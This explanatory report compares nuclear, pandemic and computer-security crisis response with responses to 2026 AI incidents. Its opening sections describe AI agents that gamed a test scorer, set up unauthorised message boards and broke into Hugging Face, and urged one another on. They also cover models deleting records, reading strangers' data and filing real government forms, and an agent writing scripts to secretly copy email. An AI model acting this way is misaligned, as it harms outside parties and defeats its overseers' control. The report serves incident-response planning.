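# Lessons from nuclear, cyber and pandemic crises for responding to advanced AI incidents

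## What an AI incident is and why planners look to older crises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or breaks the limits its operator set in a way that could cause harm. Incident response is the work that follows, from the first sign of trouble until normal operation resumes and people know the causes. Nuclear power, computer security, public health and aviation all have organised ways of doing this work, most of them built after something went badly wrong. The need for organised incident response in AI became pressing in 2026, when systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' computers.

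Those systems were agents, AI models inside software that lets them run programs, open web pages and send messages, so that they can pursue a goal for hours without anyone approving each step. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and they test new agents at length before release. Testers usually keep an agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep its actions from reaching the outside world.

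A sandbox is one form of containment, which means keeping a hazard within set limits or, if it gets out, stopping its spread. Preparedness is what an organisation has in place before an incident so that the response can work, such as plans, legal powers, trained people and equipment. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. OpenAI disclosed one on 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. After its context (the text a model works from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, but is not sure.

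### The response cycle

Computer security teams have long handled incidents in a fixed cycle. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services listed its four traditional phases in an abstract that NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published for a workshop in May: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a version for AI agents with five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent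 executive order tells US agencies to write that term, or SI, instead of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Much of the preparation stage is ordinary good security. Developers should give each agent only the access its task requires, stop agents from communicating outside intended channels, run drills, and decide in advance how to score an event's severity. More unusually, the agencies want developers to build their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, whereas most companies prepare for an intruder who may never come.

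Detection has to cover several layers, including the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. The National Law Review's summary of the ten practices mentions "canaries", decoys that developers place where no agent should be, so that any contact with them raises an alarm. Developers should also distrust the monitors, because an agent's output may contain an attack on whatever is reading it.

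Once an alarm proves real, responders preserve the evidence, which for an agent includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its logs and the actions that the controls blocked. They check the key facts with people and with models from a different family than the suspected one, look for other agents that behaved the same way, and shut the activity down. To recover, they rebuild what the agents touched and verify containment before restarting. They also report to affected parties, government and the public, which the agencies want done alongside the other stages.

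### When the AI system is the source

The three agencies coined the term "SI control incident" for cases where an AI system is the source of the danger, because the existing term, "cybersecurity incident", describes cases where a system is the target. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security law or policy.

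NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if nobody outside the company notices it. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

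The key word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, a trick known as prompt injection, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. They apply the same rule when someone has deliberately built a hidden fault into a model. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends this distinction by arguing that an agent being manipulated and an agent crossing a boundary by itself are very different events, even though they can produce similar headlines.

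A control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but it does not have to. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

The October definition is deliberately narrow. In May, two NIST officials had taken a much broader view in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). They divided incidents into those where AI is the object of an attack and those where it is the subject. The second group ranged from a model that helps someone build a bioweapon to one that invents facts. The October definition excludes misuse, since a model that helps a criminal on request is doing as it was told. The Vanguard USA reported that CISA mainly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

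It is hard for responders to tell whether an event was a control incident because that depends on who, if anyone, instructed the agent, which they tend to learn last.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, faced this difficulty. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a campaign that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end over a weekend, with more than 17,000 events recorded in the attacker's log. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. When staff tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters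 blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a downloaded Chinese model, on their own machines.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The same event was a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face and a control incident at OpenAI, and for most of a week neither company could see both parts of it.

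OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first sign of the incident to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents came to use the service as an improvised message board, although they had no permission to communicate, and by 26 May an agent had also used it to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They closed one known route and removed exposed credentials, and rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents had internet access again and a new message board.

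The test, called ExploitGym, consists of tasks that require a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most its models could do. Some tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began to search elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. From 11 to 13 July agents combined such credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and to take more credentials and a limited amount of private data.

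Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its side. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack started and nearly ten weeks after the first note.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

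OpenAI said in its July statement that the models were looking for test solutions when they broke into another company. The investigators found instead that the most common reason among the hundreds of agents involved, as far as their written reasoning shows, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Within about four hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Some had also read the published paper on the test and inferred from it that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this.

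Some agents noted in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and withdrew. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after a fellow agent sent it a "GO" message. This case is hard to fit to the federal definition. Both agents belonged to OpenAI, so they plausibly acted without instruction. If the message had come from another company's agent, someone would have to decide whether a misbehaving program counts as an "adversarial source".

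OpenAI blames training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to give up, and missing safeguards. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company says the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is believable, but it is weaker evidence about the system OpenAI had in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. METR and Redwood had agreed to leave safeguards and the extent of the breach out of their study, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for those points. OpenAI prepared that report with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike.

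People also disagree about what to call the event. Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that regaining control is difficult, costly or impossible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI prefers "warning shot" and describes loss of control as a possibility. The company locked away the model and delayed its largest planned training run for weeks, so "costly" seems a fair description and Russell's usage is defensible.

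### Other incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of the disclosed cases. In July Anthropic began to disclose others, in which its security tests had mistakenly given models a live internet connection. By September it had described four, which Hindustan Times lists. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before it backed off, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Human error made all four cases possible. The federal definition can still cover them, because its examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that people introduced.

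An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government server and wrote files to it, and Australia opened a forensic investigation, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The case became public in September and appears to be the June access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

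In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live US State Department site, without any break-in. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the practice page failed to load, so it found the real form and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, Hoefer writes, and the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

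On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of them "critical" and had discovered both only months after they happened. In late July, the company had said its review had so far found nothing else on the level of Hugging Face. Even a developer's candid first account of its own incidents is evidently provisional.

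### Why planners look to older crises

AI incidents are numerous if the term is defined broadly. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reports of loss of control, recorded 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate yet. METR has documented dozens of cases across the major companies, according to The Decoder. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) takes its much larger figure from an Axios report, though most of those events caused no known harm in the real world. Broad definitions also cover cases like entry 1697 of the AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), in which a Californian police officer used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

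These counts measure different things, and none of them measures what planners most need to know: how often a small failure grows into a large one, and what stops it from growing. There are perhaps a dozen serious cases from 2026. Their known harms are stolen data, deleted records and a great deal of lost engineering time. No AI incident has yet been a disaster on the scale of a reactor accident or an epidemic, so no government has learned from experience who should take charge of one, whom to warn first or which powers it would lack.

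Other fields have learned from crises that did great harm. Nuclear operators keep a hazard they created behind barriers, much as AI developers keep an agent in a sandbox. Public health officials deal with hazards that copy themselves, as software can. Safety regimes such as aviation's collect reports of near misses because, Hoefer argues, these can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once.

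Computer security is the most readily available precedent, and the US government has already chosen it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI incident response to existing doctrine, and the October practices build on NIST's standing guide, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. But NIST has doubts about the fit. More than 400 people attended its May workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the report warns that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. A system can be technically secure and still do damage through a bad decision. Participants also feared that agents would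 fail faster than people can respond. In that case, a response cycle that needs a human decision at every stage would start late each time.

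## How to tell whether a past crisis is a good guide

NIST's doubts about the computer security cycle would apply in some form to any precedent. A past crisis always resembles a new one in some respects, and the resemblance that comes to mind first may not be the one that matters. The best-known method for checking this is in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book for government decision-makers by two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May.

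### Known, unclear and presumed

Before comparing the present case with a past one, the decision-maker sorts what is believed about the present case into three lists. "Known" covers what the evidence supports, "unclear" covers the gaps, and "presumed" covers what people take for granted, often because of a past event. *Reasoning from History* (May, Neustadt and Zelikow, 1996), a Harvard course outline, asked students to look for President Johnson's critical presumptions about Vietnam in the summer of 1965 and the past events that had shaped them.

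The next step is to list the likenesses and differences between the present case and the past one. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) reduces the method to five questions, one for each list. The working checklist from NASA's history office also includes steps for staff to define their objectives and options before they turn to analogies. Writing the lists takes time, partly by design, because Neustadt and May wanted to slow what War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the "plunge toward action".

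On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it was unclear which model had powered the agents. Anyone reasoning from earlier break-ins would have wrongly presumed that a person had ordered the attack.

May and colleagues thought that tracing an issue back to its beginning was a better use of history than drawing analogies. For the July attack, that would mean starting with the note an agent left on 12 May and asking what people at OpenAI understood at each point afterwards. But a new kind of incident has only a short history of its own, so planners will use analogies anyway.

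### The swine flu programme of 1976

Neustadt had already studied a decision in which one analogy did great harm, the US government's 1976 decision to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed that decision from files and interviews at the request of the next health secretary, who wanted lessons for his own use.

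In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of them, one of whom had died. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, many of them young adults. By March investigators knew of thirteen sick men, and blood tests suggested up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a later account by the then director of the national institute for infectious diseases, puts the number at about 200. The investigators found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world, and an ordinary flu strain had become dominant at Fort Dix.

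Few facts were known, and much of the rest was presumption. It was unclear whether the virus would spread and, if it did, how severe the illness would be. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the virus's surface proteins change sharply. Many also thought that pandemics occurred about once a decade. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu specialist, put the interval at exactly eleven years, based on three dates: 1946, 1957 and 1968.

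The situation also differed from 1918 in important ways. Doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many flu patients, and the virus had been mild when it last circulated in people, in the 1920s. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were far less devastating than that of 1918. The experts who advised the CDC on 10 March knew most of this, and none expected a literal repeat. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, though they didn't discuss the numbers.

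These doubts faded as the advice moved up through the government. David Sencer, who ran the CDC, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and stressed the virus's relation to that of 1918, but did not estimate how severe it would be. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, heard about the threat at a staff meeting that turned to stories of 1918. Later that morning he wrote to the budget director that, on current projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year. He had merged two separate uncertainties, whether the virus would spread widely and whether it would be severe. If each had a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both would be one in 2,500.

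Mathews also gave President Ford a new history of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. Neustadt and Fineberg partly blame the memory of 1918, but they do not blame party politics. Several officials and scientists had their own goals, such as winning more respect for preventive medicine, and the fear of another pandemic like 1918's brought them together.

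One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at the March meeting when the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everybody to stockpiling the vaccine, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg turned his point into a question for any expert panel: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" They would have preferred to make the vaccine at once but begin mass vaccination only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a set size.

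Sencer's staff had a serious reason not to wait. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while infection made people ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in the meantime. Some leading sceptics later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. There was no second outbreak, so nobody knows whether that would have been quick enough.

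Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over manufacturers' insurance and children's doses. By 16 December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice the previous record for a flu season. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a total of over 45 million, which probably includes the military and veterans' programmes that Neustadt and Fineberg count separately.

In late November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis. A state official called the CDC, where a physician showed no interest in a single case. Within a week the official had three more cases, and other states soon reported their own. A CDC survey of neurologists in eleven states then suggested that vaccinated people ran a higher risk. By January, their estimated risk was eleven times that of unvaccinated people, but still only about 1 in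 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death.

Most people would have accepted such odds during a pandemic. But that autumn only one person in the country caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs, so the vaccine offered almost no benefit to justify the risk. Officials also felt they could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had yet measured. Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. Later research on other flu vaccines has been more reassuring. Most of the risk estimates reviewed in *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* are consistent with chance.

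People continued to predict pandemics by counting the years since the last one. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), which Sencer wrote with the colleague who had planned the programme, quoted a 2005 newspaper article suggesting that a pandemic might be due because 37 years had passed since the last. A virus of swine origin did cause a pandemic in 2009. Sencer had been right to take such a virus seriously, but the eleven-year cycle had nothing to do with the 2009 pandemic.

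### A reactor, a worm, a pathogen and an AI agent

The 1976 planners compared one flu with another, but AI planners have to compare entirely different hazards, so it helps to choose the points of comparison first. Six properties largely determine what responders can do about a reactor, a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself between machines), a pathogen or an AI agent.

| Property | Reactor | Computer worm | Pathogen | AI agent |
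|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and location | Known sites, measured fuel | Estimates from network traffic | Estimates from tests on people | Known on the developer's machines if records are good; unknown once the weights are public |
| Visibility of a release | High, with instruments | Often high, unless the author made it quiet | Low until people fall ill | Low, since its actions can look like ordinary use |
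| Speed of spread | Hours to days, with the wind | Minutes to days | Days per infection, months worldwide | Hours in July 2026; potentially faster |
| Copying | None | Copies itself | Copies itself inside its hosts | Easy to copy, expensive to run |
| Adaptation to the response | None | Little, unless its author changes it | Slow, through mutation | Fast, within a single incident |
| Owner of the means to stop it | The plant's operator, under a regulator | Software makers, network operators and the owner of every machine | Governments, vaccine makers, doctors and the public | The developer, or whoever runs the copy |

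Regulators know where every civil reactor is and how much fuel it holds. Health officials have to estimate how far a pathogen has spread. At Fort Dix, blood tests revealed many more infections than there were sick men. Network operators can usually estimate how far a worm has spread because infected machines send out traffic while looking for new targets. AI agents are easy to count while they run on their developer's machines, and METR and Redwood counted them there after the July attack. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody knows how many copies there are or where they run.

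Crises differ in how easily they can be detected. Radiation is invisible, but instruments pick up tiny amounts of it, which is how Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Instruments help only if people read them correctly, and the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not. A fast-spreading computer worm is usually noticed because it clogs networks. Flu can pass between people with few symptoms, and in 1976 some experts feared that it was spreading undetected and would break out the following winter. An AI agent that logs in with a valid password looks much like a legitimate user. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

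Fallout from a reactor travels as fast as the wind carries it and thins out on the way, because nothing outside the plant produces more. A virus copies itself, but each new infection takes days. Worms can spread faster than people can respond. In 2003, the Slammer worm reached most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. The July agents were slower, taking hours to work out a way of cheating on the test. They spread a technique rather than creating more agents; OpenAI had started all of them.

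Nuclear reactors don't copy themselves, but computer worms and biological viruses do, using their hosts' resources. Anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy the file, but the copy does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware, which for the most capable models means a large number of expensive chips. If an escaped model ran on a cloud provider's hardware, the provider might notice it.

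AI agents can adapt to a particular countermeasure within days, as they did in July when they replaced the message board that OpenAI had wiped. The closest precedent is a human intruder, so on this point computer security is a better guide than the other fields. A damaged reactor can surprise its operators, but it does not adapt to get around their countermeasures. A worm follows its code, though its author may release a new version when defenders block the old one. Flu viruses mutate without foresight, and vaccine makers must update their vaccines from season to season.

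The last property is who has the power to stop the crisis. One company runs a reactor, and a regulator can order it to shut down. Stopping a worm requires a fix from the software's maker and then action by thousands of owners. In 1976, vaccinating people against flu depended on four manufacturers and their insurers, state and local health departments, and each person's agreement to a shot. Some states vaccinated 80 per cent of their adults and others no more than 10 per cent. In July, Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off. If a model is downloadable, whoever is running it has that power.

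An agent on its developer's own machines is like a reactor in that someone can count the running copies and one company can stop them, which helps responders. If the weights get out, both advantages disappear, and public health and the response to computer worms become better guides. A plan that relies on a single precedent will probably fail in one of these situations.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

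AI researchers have examined nuclear history more thoroughly than any other precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and reports that draw lessons from it. Each had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. This selection leans towards people who find the comparison useful, since someone who thinks it worthless is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. Hatz reports the critics' objections, but her favourable verdict on the analogy partly reflects how she chose the works.

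She sorts them into four groups by the problem they address. The first covers the early years of a new technology, such as the period when scientists could see that an atomic bomb was possible but nobody had built one. The second covers rivalry between states, and the third covers international institutions and agreements. The fourth covers safety regulation within a country and is the closest to incident response.

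Hatz also finds researchers most optimistic here. Nuclear regulators expect operators to show in advance that certain risks will stay below a set limit, and several of the works recommend the same for AI developers. One proposes that developers decide beforehand which events they will have to report. These ideas transfer fairly easily because they are duties on a company and do not depend on nuclear physics.

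The nuclear comparison is weaker for international control. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most analyses in the review stress the obstacles. Software is harder to track than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, and the technology may advance faster than any new agency can keep up with. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

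Some researchers want to control the specialised chips that AI needs, much as governments control uranium. The parallel is reasonable, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. But its advocates acknowledge that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and that nuclear history has no real equivalent of publishing a trained model's weights.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. People can use it to find concepts, make bold proposals respectable again, or avoid a mistake. Her examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will probably meet the same response.

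This argument is convincing for people who are looking for ideas. But someone writing a shutdown procedure needs to know whether it will work, and a procedure that worked in a past crisis can fail in an AI incident because the two situations differ.

### The case for precedents and the case against

The main argument for using precedents is that the alternative is to improvise. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little attention to how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. It recommends nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity as models because all three have had to coordinate many organisations against rare, severe events. These fields have developed similar tools, including early warning, decisions made in advance and resources already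 in place. Because their hazards are so different, the similarity suggests that the tools address a problem of organisation, which AI shares. This evidence is not conclusive, since the fields may also have copied one another.

A more practical argument is that officials will use analogies whether or not anyone recommends them. NASA's outline says that people apply history to daily decisions "usually subconsciously", and Mathews's staff brought up 1918 without a historian's prompting. If the comparison is written down, colleagues can at least object to it.

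Mengesha also notes limits to the comparison with past crises. A nuclear accident or a disease outbreak is a fairly definite event, whereas an AI failure may begin in one field and do its damage in another, or build up gradually among vulnerable users. The older institutions also had decades to learn from failures and earn trust. Institutions for AI may have much less time, and AI failures may be too harmful to learn from in that way. If so, copying the older institutions as they are today would leave out the slow process that made them work.

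Historians also object that each great crisis happened only once, a point Hatz takes from the works she reviewed. Nobody can rerun 1976 with a vaccine stockpile and a trigger for using it, or the 1940s with a fairer plan for nuclear control, so a persuasive account of why things turned out as they did may still be wrong.

Studying only institutions that survived can also bias the lessons drawn from a crisis. Suppose that ten industries set up confidential schemes for reporting mistakes, and eight abandon them because staff do not trust the promise of confidentiality. Someone who studied only the other two would conclude that confidential reporting works. They would have no reason to ask what made staff trust the promise, which was the real cause of success. The only way to avoid this bias is to look for places where the same arrangement failed.

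A crisis remembered as a failure can also mislead. People in Washington came to remember the 1976 swine flu programme as a fiasco, even though it had vaccinated a record number of people and its surveillance had caught a rare side effect within weeks. Officials in 1976 had acted too soon with the 1918 pandemic in mind, and an official who remembered only the fiasco might wait too long in the next outbreak. Similarly, if an AI developer shut down a valuable system over a false alarm, people might respond too slowly to the next incident.

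Planners can still borrow from past institutions despite these objections, but an institution's age and reputation are poor guides to whether it suits AI. They should instead ask whether the task it performs exists for AI, and whether the conditions that made it work do too.

Nuclear inspectors, for example, keep track of dangerous material. The same task exists for AI, since governments would like to know who holds the most capable models. Inspection works because nuclear material is physical, hard to make and detectable with instruments. Chips are also physical and hard to make, but instruments largely can't detect them, and a model's weights have none of these three properties once someone has copied them. An inspectorate for chips is therefore worth considering, although it would need another way to find them. It would have hardly any means of keeping track of weights.

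## Grading how serious an event is

Responders have to decide how serious an incident is before they know much about it. Many fields use a severity scale, a fixed set of levels for grading an event, with a set response for some or all of them. The US government had no such scale for flu in 1976, when the health secretary, David Mathews, treated the chance of spread and the severity of the illness as one question. On a form with a separate line for each, he could have seen that the severity line was blank, though the form would not have improved the evidence.

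A scale also lets people act together without everyone having to study the evidence. A hospital, a minister and a foreign government can all respond to "level 5", and at a calmer time they can debate what response that level deserves. This works only if the levels are clear. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block joint action, as in climate negotiations.

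### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is mainly a way of telling the public how serious an event is. The IAEA describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one before. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. The examples below for levels 4 to 7 come from Nuclear Engineering International.

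| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire disabled safety systems |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: part of the emergency power supply failed |
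| 1 | Anomaly | A plant exceeds its operating limits |

JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale* defines three areas in which officials grade an event. "People and the environment" covers radiation doses to people nearby and releases from the site. "Radiological barriers and control" covers high radiation and spilled material inside a major facility. "Defence in depth" covers events that harmed nobody but in which the measures meant to prevent an accident did not work as intended. The highest of the three grades becomes the rating. Grades for barriers and control go no higher than level 5, and those for defence in depth no higher than level 3, both below the top of the scale.

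The country where an accident happens rates it and can issue a temporary rating while facts are missing, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*. Japan's nuclear regulator did this after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It announced a rating of 4 on 12 March, then rated three of the reactors 5 each on 18 March because their cores were damaged. On 12 April it combined the three into one event and raised the rating to 7, after estimating that they had released radioactivity equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

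Fukushima's INES rating rose from 4 to 7, which means a thousandfold increase because each step on the scale is tenfold. Part of the rise reflected a worsening accident, since two of the reactors got into serious trouble only after the first rating. But most of the radioactive material had escaped by the end of March, so the April increase came from better estimates of an earlier release. Anyone who took the new rating as a report of current conditions would have thought the accident was getting worse. The new rating also put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, which had released roughly ten times as much, because 7 is the highest INES rating.

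The emergency response didn't depend on the rating. Japan's government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on the evening of 12 March, when the accident was officially rated as having only "local consequences". International notification doesn't depend on INES either. Under a 1986 convention, a state must notify the IAEA if a release could cross its border, whatever the severity at home. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that the nuclear regime separates the decision to raise the alarm from the severity rating more clearly than the rules for health or cybersecurity do. Fukushima suggests this is wise, because a rating that needs a month of measurements can still inform the public but comes too late to trigger an evacuation.

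### Four questions and a declaration

The World Health Organization (WHO) works with much less information. Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, national officials answer four questions about an event:

- Is its public health impact serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

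If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new types of human flu, whatever the answers. Gomez and colleagues note that officials don't need to confirm the cause before notifying.

The WHO's director-general then consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, and decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern. This is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which governments don't have to follow.

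For most of the history of the International Health Regulations, the WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one, which caused problems in January 2020. The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January, when China had confirmed 557 cases, and could not agree. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration they described as "restrictive and binary", and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. When it met again on 30 January, there were 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in eighteen other countries, including some people infected outside China. The committee agreed to recommend a declaration, and the director-general declared an emergency that day.

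The lack of a middle level delayed a formal alert by about a week. It's less clear how much the delay mattered, because many governments did little in February even with the declaration in force. Some reacted more strongly on 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time.

In 2024, the World Health Organization's member states amended the International Health Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing declaration, a public health emergency of international concern. The amendments took effect in September 2025. The new level applies to a communicable disease that needs rapid action across whole governments and that is doing, or is at high risk of doing, three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption.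 In January 2020, the COVID-19 emergency committee had asked for a level below the existing declaration. The amendments did not add one, so a committee with early and ambiguous evidence would still face a yes-or-no choice about whether to declare an emergency.

A sensible severity scale has about as many levels as there are different responses. Gomez and colleagues describe how, in 2018, the agencies that coordinate international disaster relief replaced three levels with a single decision on whether to scale up. They had one emergency mode to activate, so one threshold was enough.

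### The US cyber incident schema

The US government's scale for cyber incidents, which came out with a presidential directive in July 2016, has six levels.

| Level | Test | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives | Joint federal response, with disaster agencies if there is physical damage |
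| 4 Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on national interests | Joint federal response |
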